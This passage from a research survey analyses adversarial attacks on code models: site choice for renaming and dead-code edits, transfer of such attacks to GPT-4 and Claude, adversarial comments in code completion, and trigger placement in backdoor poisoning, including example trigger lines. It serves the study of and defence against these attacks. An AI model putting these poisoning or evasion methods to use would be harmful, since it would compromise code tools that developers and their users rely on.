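| Python, no print statements | 1 | 3.83 | 6.24 |
| Python, no print statements | 5 | 7.56 | 8.54 |
| Python, variable and parameter names hidden in training | 1 | 4.88 | 5.07 |
| Python, variable and parameter names hidden in training | 5 | 0.32 | 11.01 |

With one site, choosing it rather than picking at random gave a gain of 3 to 5 points in every setting. With five sites, the gain was either 6 to 8 points or close to zero. Going from one site to five nearly doubled the gain in ordinary Python but reduced it in Java. The Java result could be because five random sites in a short function will often include the best one, but that would not account for the Python result. The paper does not explain the difference, and it gives no margins of error for these figures, so the size of the five-site gain is uncertain.

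Site choice and smoothing together also reduce the number of edits the attacker needs. The strongest attack reached a success rate of about 50% with five sites and 60% with twenty, whereas the random-site attack only began to level off after ten.

### What kind of position effect this is

One of the paper's examples is a Python method called `__call__`, which copies its arguments into an object. The random-site attack renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, and the model still predicted `call`. The site optimizer instead chose the parameter `a` and renamed it to `copies`, but the prediction did not change. With smoothing, the attack also chose `a` but renamed it to `datetime`, and the prediction became `create`.

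`key` and `a` each occur twice in this method, but the example does not show what effect `datetime` would have had at `key`. The aggregate results have the same limit as DAMP's remark about placement, because the attack finds a new token for every site it considers.

These results also don't show that any particular region of a program is weak. If the best site were a loop variable in one function and a parameter in the next, choosing sites would strengthen the attack even though neither kind was better on average. Srikant and colleagues do not report which kinds of sites their optimizer picked. Later researchers looked more closely at the code around an edit, including the type of statement that contains it and the context of an identifier. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) used identifier context to generate its edits.

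### Training against attacks that choose their site

Srikant and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. They trained one SEQ2SEQ model on attacks at random sites and another on attacks from alternating optimization with smoothing. They then attacked these two models and an ordinary one at one site per function. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Random site | Chosen site | Chosen site with smoothing |
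|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| On random-site attacks | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| On chosen-site attacks with smoothing | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Against the strongest attack, training on random sites cut the success rate from 30.25% to 19.11%, and training on chosen sites cut it to 13.75%. Only the chosen-sites model was also trained on smoothed attacks, so the difference between the two models does not measure the effect of site choice alone. Training a model on chosen sites without smoothing would have isolated that effect.

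In the same rows, choosing the site instead of using a random one gave the attacker an advantage of 3.29 points against the ordinary model, 0.88 against the model trained on random sites and 0.28 against the third. Training on random sites was therefore enough to remove most of the benefit of choosing a site.

In their next project, *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers went back to choosing sites at random and optimized only the tokens. They kept the same definition of a site, the same edits and the same limit $k$. They first pre-trained a model to give similar internal vectors to a function, a randomly edited copy and an adversarially edited copy. They then adapted the model to each task, generating new attacks once per pass through the data instead of once per batch, the usual practice in adversarial training.

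On Python code summarization, an ordinary model with no pre-training had an F1 score of 33.3 without an attack and 26.2 under a one-site attack. Standard adversarial training raised the score under attack to 32.2 and barely lowered the score without one. CLAWSAT scored 42.1 without an attack and 40.7 under attack. Most of this improvement seems to come from its less frequent attacks during training, because the same schedule brought ContraCode, an earlier model pre-trained only on random edits, to 41.0 and 39.8.

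Jia and colleagues generally trained CLAWSAT on one altered site at a time, so its F1 scores under attacks that alter more sites show how it performs beyond its usual training conditions.

| Sites attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraCode | 28.97 | 28.29 | 27.32 | 26.24 | 25.14 |
| CLAWSAT | 40.70 | 40.58 | 39.67 | 38.90 | 38.10 |

CLAWSAT lost 2.6 points as the number of sites rose from one to five, while ContraCode lost 3.8. The kind of site used in the training attacks mattered more. F1 under attack was about 35 when the adaptation stage used only insertions and about 40 when it used only replacements, such as renamings. Using both gave nearly the same score as replacements alone. A model trained only against inserted statements apparently remains vulnerable to changed names. The test attacks also fell on random sites, so CLAWSAT might score somewhat lower against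 an attacker who chose the site.

The attack's effect also depended on the type of network. The ordinary model in these tests was an LSTM, which reads tokens one after another, and the one-site attack lowered its F1 by 7.2 points. On the same task, F1 fell by 2.5 points for a transformer, an attention-based model like CodeBERT. The gain from site choice that Srikant and colleagues measured on SEQ2SEQ may therefore differ in size for transformers.

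### Pre-trained models and large language models

Gradient-based site selection requires access to the model's weights. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) calls the attack by Srikant and colleagues less practical for this reason, since companies usually run their models on remote servers. It also points out that DAMP's one-hot names do not suit CodeBERT, which splits names into fragments. The vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ have a similar limitation, because each picks a single vocabulary entry.

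An attacker without access to a model's weights can build the attack on a different model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, keeping the formulation unchanged. They attacked a 48-million-parameter SEQ2SEQ model, using smoothing and allowing changes at five sites, then gave the resulting Python functions to the large language models of the time. Each model had to pick the function's name from a list of 500. An attack succeeded if the model named the original function correctly and the altered one wrongly.

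| Model | Original functions named correctly (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SEQ2SEQ | 100 | 44.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 29.49 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4 | 25.11 |
| Claude-2 | 59.6 | 22.99 |
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 21.04 |

The attack kept about half of its strength when transferred to GPT-4. This does not necessarily mean that the sites chosen for SEQ2SEQ were also weak points for GPT-4, because Zhang and colleagues did not test random sites or random tokens on the large models. Some of the errors may come from the clutter that five edits add to a short function. They also noticed that the models' answers varied slightly between runs even at the most deterministic setting, which could account for a few more errors.

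The researchers' most effective defence requires knowing the likely kinds of edit in advance, but not where they are. They told GPT-4 which kinds of edit an attacker might make and had it write an instruction for undoing them. The instruction told the model to remove added print statements and dead code and to restore names. Adding it to the prompt reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4 to 3.86%, and GPT-4 still correctly named 95% of the unaltered functions it had previously got right. A shorter instruction that the researchers wrote by hand reduced the rate only to 16.57%.

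Attacks also transfer between newer code-search models. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) built attacks on CodeT5+ and OASIS and tested them on other models, including closed commercial ones. The attacks raised the similarity score in more than 95% of cases. This is easier than changing a predicted name, because any increase counts as success.

Other attacks choose their sites by querying the victim model. *CodeAttack* (2022) finds the tokens that most influence the model's output scores, then uses a second model to propose replacements. It therefore chooses sites before tokens, whereas alternating optimization returns to the sites after each change of tokens. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* first searches for structural edits across a program's blocks, guided by the victim's confidence in the right answer, and then renames identifiers in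 the best version it has found. It had higher success rates than four earlier attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, and dropping either stage weakened it. That test measures the benefit of combining structural edits with renaming but does not isolate the benefit of choosing one block over another.

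## The statement or block in which a change is made

Srikant and colleagues did not establish which kinds of site their optimizer chose most often. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du and colleagues allowed an attack to rename only the identifiers that appear in one type of statement, such as a loop or a return, and measured how often it succeeded. Success rates differed widely between statement types, but much of the difference comes from how many names each type contains.

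### Renaming within one type of statement

The full study ran five attacks against three models: CodeBERT, CodeGPT (which reads code from left to right) and PLBART (which has an encoder and a decoder, like CodeT5). The test of statement types covered only CodeBERT and the two attacks with the highest average success rates, MHM and WIR-Random. Both attacks replace identifiers with randomly chosen names and need only the model's outputs, not its weights.

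MHM, named after Metropolis-Hastings sampling, proposes a new name for an identifier, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how the model's output changes. It sometimes accepts a name that brings no immediate benefit, which lets it escape local optima. Du and colleagues ran it for up to 100 rounds with 30 candidate names in each. WIR-Random first replaces each identifier in turn with an "unknown" symbol and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. It then tries up to 30 random names for each identifier, starting with the one that caused the largest fall. Without any restriction on statements, MHM succeeded in 57.83% of attacks on average and WIR-Random in 38.77%, but MHM sent the model more than seven times as many queries.

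Du and colleagues used 4,000 Java examples for each of three tasks and skipped those the model got wrong. In clone detection and vulnerability detection, an attack succeeded if the predicted label changed. In summarization, where the model describes a function in a sentence, an attack succeeded if the BLEU score fell to zero. BLEU measures how many word sequences the description shares with a reference written by a person.

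The table gives MHM's success rates in percent when it could rename at most one or at most three identifiers. "Header" means the method's own name and its parameters.

| Identifiers taken from | Clones, one | Clones, three | Vulnerabilities, one | Vulnerabilities, three | Summaries, one | Summaries, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 11.01 | 17.90 | 11.16 | 19.81 | 61.32 | 88.81 |
| Return | 11.08 | 11.26 | 10.60 | 10.60 | 26.81 | 29.77 |
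| If | 15.07 | 23.37 | 12.38 | 21.07 | 24.81 | 32.40 |
| Throw | 10.81 | 13.39 | 7.37 | 7.37 | 25.21 | 27.12 |
| Try | 13.78 | 23.89 | 8.41 | 15.24 | 22.87 | 30.77 |
| For | 16.11 | 26.05 | 10.98 | 18.40 | 26.73 | 35.14 |

Du and colleagues based their discussion mainly on the three-renaming results. For clone detection, these range from 26.05% for names in for loops to 11.26% for names in return statements. For vulnerability detection, they range from 21.07% for if statements to 7.37% for throw statements. They conclude that the statement around an identifier significantly affects how likely an attack is to succeed, and that attackers should take it into account.

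### How many names a statement offers

In vulnerability detection, the rates for Return and Throw are the same with one renaming as with three. This is also true of WIR-Random, whose rates are 2.49% for Return and 1.58% for Throw at either limit. Each of these rows covers more than 2,300 programs, so these statements probably contained only one name to change. By contrast, in two of the paper's examples, the If group contains six names and the For group contains seven. The For group includes a `scanner` variable, which suggests that it covers the body of the loop as well as its first line.

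The three-renaming columns therefore often compare three changed names with one. With a single renaming, the gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 14.8 points to 5.3 in clone detection and from 13.7 to 5.0 in vulnerability detection. Return also rises from last place to fourth in clone detection and from fifth to second in summarization.

Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but the number of programs in each row allows a rough estimate. Only 741 of the clone-detection programs contained a for loop, so the 16.11% figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. Chance could readily explain the gap between For and If, but not the gap between For and Throw. In summarization, the five statement types other than the header all fall between 22.87% and 26.81%, and sampling error could account for the whole spread.

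Even the one-renaming columns do not isolate the effect of location, because a renaming changes every occurrence of a name. Assuming that a loop includes its body, the groups in the method `countAbove` would be as follows.

| Group | Names in `countAbove` |
|---|---|
| Header | `countAbove`, `values`, `limit` |
| For | `v`, `values`, `limit`, `total` |
| If | `v`, `limit`, `total` |
| Return | `total` |

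Renaming `total` produces the same program whether the name is counted in the Return group or the If group. Every name in Return is also in If, and every name in If is also in For. In this method, an attacker who could test every name in a group would therefore do at least as well with For as with Return, even if loops had no effect on the model's output.

A larger group also gives the attacker more chances when only one renaming is allowed. Suppose that any single name has an 11% chance of working, roughly the rate for Return in clone detection, and that the attack can test each name before settling on one. With two independent names, the chance of success is

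$$1-(1-0.11)^2 \approx 0.21$$

This is already higher than the 16.11% measured for For. The groups also come from different programs. Functions with loops probably tend to be longer and contain more identifiers, and Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often on programs with more identifiers.

The number of names available to rename does not fully explain the differences in success rate. In vulnerability detection, Return and Throw both seem to offer one name, yet MHM succeeded 10.60% of the time with Return and 7.37% with Throw. The rate for Try nearly doubles when the attack may rename three names, so Try offers several, but with one renaming it reached only 8.41%, below Return. WIR-Random also did better with Return than with Try or Throw. A returned variable may matter more to the model than a caught exception, wherever the two appear. Testing whether the statement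 itself matters would require programs that contain both types of statement, with one name found only in the first and another found only in the second, each occurring equally often.

The header results in summarization are much harder to attribute to the number of names. A single renaming in the header succeeded 61.32% of the time, compared with 26.81% for the next group, and WIR-Random shows a similar gap, 46.84% to 15.32%. With three renamings, MHM succeeded 88.81% of the time when limited to the header, close to the 93.80% it reached when it could rename anything. A method's name is often a short summary of what the method does, so relying on it would help a summarizer. The absolute rates are probably high partly because CodeBERT's summaries scored only 18.75 out of 100 on BLEU before any attack, so they had little overlap with the reference summaries to lose.

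In the other two tasks, header names did no better than several other groups. If the model were especially sensitive to the first line of a function, the effect should appear in all three tasks. It appears only where the method's name helps give the answer, which suggests that the name's role matters more than its position.

### BeamAttack: searching the promising statements first

Du and colleagues turned their ranking into an attack called BeamAttack. For clone detection, it searches names from for loops first, then names from if statements, try statements, the header, throw statements and return statements, in that order, and finally all other names. This order matches MHM's three-renaming results, except that If and Try are swapped. Return comes last among the named groups because of its low score, which probably reflects a shortage of names.

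Within each group, BeamAttack keeps the best two altered programs for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarization, instead of just one. In each round, it uses a version of CodeBERT to generate 30 similar names for each identifier in the group and chooses the one that most reduces the victim model's confidence in the correct answer. It then keeps the best programs from the old and new sets and repeats. The maximum number of rounds is the number of names in the group multiplied by a weight, which is 1 for the top-ranked type and proportionally lower for the rest. After the last group, the attack makes another pass over the names it has already changed, since a name it rejected earlier may work better now.

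The comparison was with ALERT, the attack from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, which also restricts itself to natural-looking names. BeamAttack had a higher success rate in all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset. The average relative gain was 20.85%, with 11.98% fewer queries, according to the paper's results section; its conclusion gives 21.30% and 14.62%. The success rates against CodeBERT, in percent, were:

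| Task and dataset | BeamAttack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, BigCloneBench | 22.43 | 14.48 |
| Clone detection, Google Code Jam | 11.84 | 6.85 |
| Vulnerability detection, OWASP | 5.04 | 4.23 |
| Vulnerability detection, Juliet | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Summarization, CodeSearchNet | 51.46 | 48.58 |
| Summarization, TL-CodeSum | 44.23 | 31.87 |

The ranking came from the first dataset listed for each task, but BeamAttack's relative advantage was at least as large on the second, so the gain does not depend on reusing the same data. On OWASP, BeamAttack succeeded only 5.04% of the time, compared with 21.07% for MHM limited to three names from if statements. MHM's replacement names did not have to look natural, which may have helped more than a good choice of statement.

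The paper illustrates the ranking's value with a function that has a path traversal flaw, which lets unchecked input reach a file path. Programmers often check input in an if statement, which might explain why names there influence the prediction. But the successful attack on this function renamed six identifiers, and one of them, `doSomething`, was not in the If group, so changing the names in the if statements may not have been enough.

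BeamAttack differs from ALERT in both its search method and the order in which it considers statements, and Du and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. Running the same search with a random or reversed order would have shown what the ranking contributes.

*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence by comparing search methods on three models and four tasks. Greedy search, which keeps only the best program at each step, succeeded 45.14% of the time. Beam search, keeping two programs, reached 46.10% but needed 76% more queries. A genetic algorithm, which is part of ALERT, reached 49.28%. Beam search alone therefore seems unlikely to explain BeamAttack's advantage, and the ranking or the way BeamAttack refreshes its candidate names after each change may account for more of it.

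Wen and colleagues also varied how the attack chooses which variable to rename first. Recalculating each variable's importance after every change gave 46.13%, and ranking the variables by trial replacements instead of masking gave 45.76%, both within a percentage point of ordinary greedy search. When an attack can rename every variable, the order probably affects how much computation it needs more than whether it eventually succeeds.

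Later comparisons did not reproduce BeamAttack's lead. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) reports that its attack, ITGen, improved on ALERT's success rate by 47.98% on average and on BeamAttack's by 69.70%, which implies that BeamAttack was weaker than ALERT. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (September 2026), Duan and colleagues also found BeamAttack behind ALERT, with 14.16% against ALERT's 17.85% in clone detection and 37.26% against 48.44% in summarization. They used BigCloneBench and CodeSearchNet, as Du and colleagues had, but replaced PLBART with CodeT5.

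Differences in set-up may partly explain the differing results. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT in summarization was 48.58% in the 2023 study and 62.50% in the 2026 one, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table. Still, a fixed ranking of statement types has not reliably helped attackers.

### Inserting dead code block by block

Duan and colleagues' attack, Strike, searches a program's blocks instead of ranking statement types in advance. A parser first divides the program into statement blocks (declarations, assignments and calls) and control-structure blocks (mainly conditionals and loops). Where blocks are nested, Strike keeps only the innermost ones so that edits cannot overlap.

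For each block, a language model writes ten versions with a few harmless lines added. Strike discards versions that do not parse and keeps the five most similar to the original. It then tests up to three altered programs at a time. If the best of them lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct answer, Strike uses it as the new starting point and adds further untried edits. After two batches without improvement, it narrows the search and eventually stops. For summarization, Strike uses BLEU instead of the model's confidence.

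If dead code alone fails, Strike rewrites control structures, then reorders independent statements and finally renames identifiers. The attack averaged 5.4 language-model requests per program in clone detection, 3.7 in vulnerability detection and 4.2 in summarization. Each request covers one block, so the attack usually had few locations to choose from.

Strike's average success rates against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 were 35.50% in clone detection, 98.54% in vulnerability detection and 73.51% in summarization. CODA, an earlier attack that also combines structural edits with renaming, reached 24.55% in clone detection and 93.32% in vulnerability detection, and cannot be used for summarization. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model from 2024, Strike succeeded in 99.96% of attacks on vulnerability detection.

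The near-perfect results in vulnerability detection were obtained against weak detectors. Before any attack, the three main models were right only about 64% of the time on a task with two possible labels. Duan and colleagues call the dataset Juliet, but its training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as those Wen and colleagues give for another dataset, Devign, so the source of the functions is uncertain.

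The results by label help to rule out a simple length effect. Against CodeBERT, Strike turned 99.23% of correctly identified vulnerable functions into "benign" and 98.50% of benign ones into "vulnerable". Bian and colleagues found that a detector can be more likely to classify longer functions as vulnerable, so added length alone might be expected to push predictions only towards "vulnerable".

Duan and colleagues removed one kind of edit at a time to measure what each contributed. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks.

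| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95 | 65.86 | 64.74 |
| No dead code | 67.04 | 61.38 | 58.15 |
| No control-structure rewriting | 69.76 | 58.63 | 55.76 |
| No statement reordering | 71.36 | 60.55 | 57.31 |
| No structural edits at all | 63.04 | 53.23 | 48.38 |
| No renaming | 28.89 | 29.31 | 37.52 |

Dropping dead code entirely caused a drop of 4 to 10 points, so choosing its block well instead of at random probably adds less than that. Renaming contributed far more, 27 to 48 points.

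The effect of location itself remains unmeasured, and Strike's search cannot reveal it either, because the language model writes new lines for each block.

### Models that complete code

For models that write code, the relevant measure of position is the distance between the change and the point where the model continues the program. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, compared seven positions for an adversarial comment in the input to StarCoder-3B. Placing the comment on the line directly above the completion gave the best balance between causing insecure suggestions and keeping the code functional. This is consistent with *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, which reports that attacks become less effective as the distance grows.

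## Where triggers are placed when a model is poisoned

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger's position twice, first in the poisoned training examples and later in the code meant to activate the backdoor. Four studies from 2020 to 2023 placed triggers in the training examples at positions ranging from the top of every function to a randomly chosen statement, and most of their attacks worked. None of the studies set out to measure the effect of position, so their evidence on it is indirect.

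### Four ways of placing a trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, attacked models that predict a method's name. They define a backdoor as two functions: a trigger operation $t$, which changes the input program $x$, and a target operation $r$, which changes the correct output $y$. The success rate is the probability that the trained model $F$ gives the altered output for the altered program:

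$$\mathbb{P}\,[F(t(x)) = r(y)]$$

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) still uses this pair of operations. The operation $t$ includes choosing where to put the trigger, and the same $t$ produces both the poisoned training examples and the triggered test programs. A study that follows this definition therefore never tests the trigger under a placement rule different from the one used in training.

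Their fixed trigger, the line `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, goes at the beginning of every poisoned method. It never prints anything, because `random()` doesn't return negative numbers. They also tried a grammatical trigger, which uses a small set of rules to generate new dead code for each example. This code consists of an `if` or a `while`, a condition that is always false, and a message to print or raise as an error. They don't specify a separate position for this second trigger.

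Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used similar dead code against code search in *You See What I Want You to See*. Their trigger imports Python's logging module and includes a loop that runs zero times. They added it at the start of the function body in training examples whose description contained a chosen word, such as "file". The aim was to make the model rank any code with the trigger highly for queries containing that word. They don't state where they placed the trigger in testing, but their worked examples show it in the same position. In one example, a snippet that deletes a file through an unsafe system command rose from ninth place to first.

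CodePoisoner, the attack that introduced `testo_init`, varies the place more. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, gave it four kinds of trigger:

- **Renaming:** a method or variable gets a name chosen by the attacker. Li and colleagues don't explain how they picked the variable.
- **Constant unfolding:** a randomly chosen constant becomes an arithmetic expression, such as `(4+6)*2`.
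- **Dead code:** a declaration such as `int ret_val_ = 1726;` goes after a randomly chosen statement.
- **Generated code:** a language model continues the program after a randomly chosen statement. Unlike the other three, this can change what the program does.

BadCode, an attack presented in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adds a short suffix to an existing name, so that `function()` might become `function_aux()`. It picks at random between the function's name and the variable that occurs least often in the function. In the example method `countAbove`, the candidates would be R1 and one of `values`, `limit` and `v`, which tie for rarest at two occurrences each. `total` would never get the suffix because it occurs four times. Sun and colleagues chose the rarest variable to make the change less noticeable, not to teach the model anything about position.

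The table shows the placements and main results. In the first two rows, success is the share of triggered programs that the model named `create entry`. In the CodePoisoner rows, it is the share of examples that switched to the attacker's label or output. The code-search rows give ANR, which was between about 44% and 50% before the attacks.

| Trigger | Place in training | Place in testing | Poisoning rate | Result |
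|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code, method naming | Fixed, start of the method | Same | 1% and 5% | Success 93.6–99.9% |
| Grammatical dead code, method naming | Not stated | Same operation as in training | 1% and 5% | Success 78.0–99.9% |
| Fixed logging code, code search ("file") | Fixed, head of the function body | Not stated, but the same in the examples | 6.2% | ANR 4.43–29.07% |
| CodePoisoner, renaming | Method name or a variable | Not described separately | 2% | Success 99.80–100% |
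| CodePoisoner, dead code | Random, after any statement | Not described separately | 2% | Success 99.42–100% |
| BadCode, one suffix per target word | Random, function name or rarest variable | Not stated | 5.1–11.9% | ANR 8.28–16.38% |

The studies also worked under different limits on where a trigger can go. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's token-sequence model read at most 128 tokens in training, which favours a trigger at the top. Sun and colleagues point out that the logging trigger does not work in Java, which forbids import statements inside a function body. In clone detection, the attacker also has to choose which of the two functions gets the trigger, and Li and colleagues' example renames the second function.

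### What the success rates reveal about position

CodePoisoner's dead-code results are the most informative about position, because the trigger could go after any statement. Li and colleagues measured success only on examples for which the poisoned model did not already give the target output. In defect detection, the poisoned CodeBERT model classified 99.42% of the functions it had labeled defective as non-defective once the trigger was added.

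If the test placements were as random as the training placements, an average this high means that the trigger could have failed much more often only in kinds of places that the random choice rarely picked. Suppose that one trigger in five landed inside a loop, and that every failure happened there. The failure rate in loops would then be 0.58% divided by 0.2, or 2.9%, so the trigger would still have worked 97.1% of the time in loops.

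The same figure implies that CodeBERT's length limit cut off at most 0.58% of the triggers, because a trigger past the cut-off cannot change the prediction. That is surprisingly few for random placement in C functions, some of which are probably long. Perhaps triggers were placed more often in the part of the function that the model reads, in which case the result is not evidence about triggers in the rest of the function.

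Random placement does not guarantee success. Li and colleagues also tested BadNet, an older attack that inserts the word `cf` at random positions without regard to grammar. On defect and clone detection, it succeeded only 72% to 79% of the time, compared with at least 99% for CodePoisoner's dead code. Both attacks placed their triggers at random, so the difference probably comes from the triggers themselves. Li and colleagues found `cf` in about 2.7% of clean samples. If it was similarly common in the training data, more clean examples than poisoned ones contained it, and most of those clean examples would have trained the model to ignore it. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) likewise found that rare tokens make more successful triggers.

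BadCode, which varies trigger placement, outperformed the logging attack, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position either. Sun and colleagues tested both attacks on CodeBERT and CodeT5 with three target words. The average ANR was 47.36% without a backdoor, 27.72% with the fixed logging trigger and 11.13% with BadCode. When they started from the eleventh result instead of the middle of the list, BadCode lifted 78.75% of snippets into the top ten, compared with 64.90% for the logging attack.

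BadCode's advantage seems to depend heavily on its choice of suffix. It picks suffixes that are common in code matching the target word but uncommon in code matching other frequent query words. For "file" on CodeBERT, five such suffixes produced ANRs from 10.42% to 26.98%. Four suffixes picked without this method averaged 44.87%, barely better than no attack, and one pushed the snippets further down the list. Differences of this size could easily hide the effect of placement.

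An attack's success also depends on the model and the attacker's goal, even when the trigger's position stays the same. With the logging code always at the top, Wan and colleagues reached an ANR of 4.43% on a recurrent network and 7.91% on a small transformer, but the attack was weaker on CodeBERT, with an ANR of 29.07%. They attribute CodeBERT's resistance to its pre-training. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also used the same fixed trigger in the same place for a harder target, making the model put the word "new" before the name it would otherwise have predicted. Success stayed below 70% even with 10% of the data poisoned, and below 20% in Python.

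The same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned examples, depending on the size of the training set. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* reports that a rate of 0.01% had no effect on CodeT5 with 10,000 training samples (one poisoned example) but worked with 200,000 (20 poisoned examples). CodePoisoner's 2% rate was about 440 examples in defect detection. The logging attack used between 10,000 and 26,000 poisoned examples but had a much weaker effect on CodeBERT, probably because flipping one of two labels is easier than moving a snippet above hundreds of others in a ranking.

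### Does fixed placement tie the trigger to its place?

A plausible hypothesis is that varied placement teaches a model to ignore where the trigger is, while fixed placement may make the backdoor depend on that place. To see why, write $s \oplus_p t^*$ for a snippet $s$ with the trigger $t^*$ at place $p$. The poisoned part of the training loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\;L\big(f_\theta(s\oplus_p t^*),\,y^*\big)$$

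where $P$ describes how often the attacker uses each place. If $P$ covers the whole function, a model that responds to the trigger only at the top gets many poisoned examples wrong, and training corrects it. If $P$ always picks the top, a model that responds to the trigger anywhere and a model that responds only at the top have the same loss. The training data cannot decide between them, so the outcome depends on which solution the network learns more easily.

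Some networks could learn the narrower rule. A trigger that always follows the function's first line will usually be among the early tokens, and CodeBERT could use its position vectors to detect it there. If the trigger always replaces the function name, the model could also use the surrounding code, because the name always comes just before the parameter list. Code2seq could use the syntax-tree paths between the trigger and the rest of the method, which change if the trigger moves into a loop.

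But fixed placement may not matter much, because triggers are rare. Attackers choose strings that programmers hardly ever write, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Li and colleagues found none of CodePoisoner's triggers in 500 clean samples. The training data therefore contain few or no correctly labelled examples with the trigger in another place. The string alone predicts the attacker's output almost perfectly, and using its position as well would not improve the model's predictions during training. So a trigger that was always at the top in training would probably still work further down, though perhaps less reliably.

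Varied placement could also make a backdoor harder to learn, because the model sees fewer examples of the trigger at each position. Experiments that varied the trigger's wording instead of its position suggest how large this effect might be. For code2seq on Python with 1% poisoning, the fixed trigger succeeded 97.9% of the time and the grammatical one, whose wording varies, 78.0%. At 5% poisoning, the rates were nearly equal, at 98.8% and 98.5%. In code search, BadCode's average ANR worsened from 11.13% to 23.24% when it drew each suffix at random from a set of five. If varying the position has a similar effect to varying the wording, an attacker may need more poisoned examples to get a trigger that works in every position.

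Evidence from ordinary text supports the same conclusion. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) added the trigger phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive reviews. The poisoned reviews kept their correct labels, which makes the backdoor harder to learn because the model can already predict the label from the rest of the review. The attack worked better, and transferred better to other review datasets, when the phrase was at the start or end of the text than when it was placed at random. The study suggests that the phrase does not follow from the surrounding text when it appears in the middle of a review. A declaration between two statements fits the grammar of a program, which might help explain why CodePoisoner's random placement did not have the same problem.

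That experiment used the same placement in training and testing, so it shows which placements are easy to learn but not whether the trigger still works when moved. A literature search found no experiment on code models that trains with the trigger in one place and tests it in another, although one may exist. In later work on removing backdoors, Sun and colleagues moved a finished trigger among the names in a single function, but they did not compare training placements.

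A direct test would train one model on poisoned examples with a declaration always at I1, the top of the function, and another on examples with the same declaration at random insertion points. Testing both models at every insertion point would distinguish between the two explanations. If fixed placement makes the trigger depend on its position, the attack's success rate should fall for the first model as the declaration moves away from I1, but stay level for the second. CodePoisoner's results already suggest how the second model would behave. There are no comparable results for the first, because the studies that always put their trigger at the top apparently left it there in testing.

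A third model could test the argument from rarity. Its training data would also include correctly labeled programs with the declaration elsewhere, so a model that responded to the string alone would mislabel them. If only this third model became sensitive to position, the cause would be these counterexamples rather than fixed placement itself.

### Six aspects of a trigger, and a missing one

Researchers who classify triggers have paid little attention to where in the code they go. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, compare ten poisoning studies, including all four above, according to six aspects of trigger design:

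1. the stage of training at which the trigger enters the model
2. whether the trigger lies in one part of the input or several, such as the code and a comment
3. whether the attacker poisons random samples or only samples with a certain property
4. whether the trigger's content is fixed or varies between samples
5. whether the trigger changes the meaning of the code
6. how many tokens the trigger has

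*A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) had already listed six aspects of the same kind. Two of the headings contain the word "location", but they refer to the stage of training and the choice of training samples, not to a place inside the program. The survey therefore classifies a declaration that always goes at the top the same way as one that goes after a random statement.

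The 2024 taxonomy comes closest to addressing position when it defines a trigger with several tokens. Other code may separate the tokens, but they must always appear in the same order. The definition does not specify where the whole trigger goes. The taxonomy also omits BadCode's choice between adding its suffix to a function name or a variable, because Hussain and colleagues treat the target word in the query as the trigger, not the suffix in the code.

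### A backdoor that responds to length

Some backdoors depend on position because the attacker trained the model to respond to it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give an attacker's answer whenever the input reached a certain length. The attacker adds no special word or statement to the poisoned examples, which are ordinary texts of the required length with the wrong label.

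This work is not specific to code. The main tests attacked general language models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the basic tasks included sorting news articles by topic and answering general-knowledge questions. The attacker could set the trigger as a minimum length, a range or an exact length. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's answer for 100% of inputs that met the condition, for all three types of trigger. Gemma-3 did so for 96.88% with an exact length and 99.49% with a minimum. Ninety poisoned samples were enough for an average success rate of 91.43%.

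Wen and colleagues then investigated what triggered the backdoor. They took a version of Gemma-3 whose backdoor activated at 90 tokens and gave it articles of only 30 to 60 tokens. They kept the text the same but changed the position numbers that the model attaches to the tokens. In this type of model, attention depends on the difference between two tokens' position numbers. Adding the same constant to every number does not change the differences, since $(i+c)-(j+c)=i-j$. Multiplying every number by $k$ also multiplies the differences by $k$, since $ki-kj=k(i-j)$.

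| Change to the position numbers | Short articles given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 | 24.2% |
| Add 80 | 24.2% |
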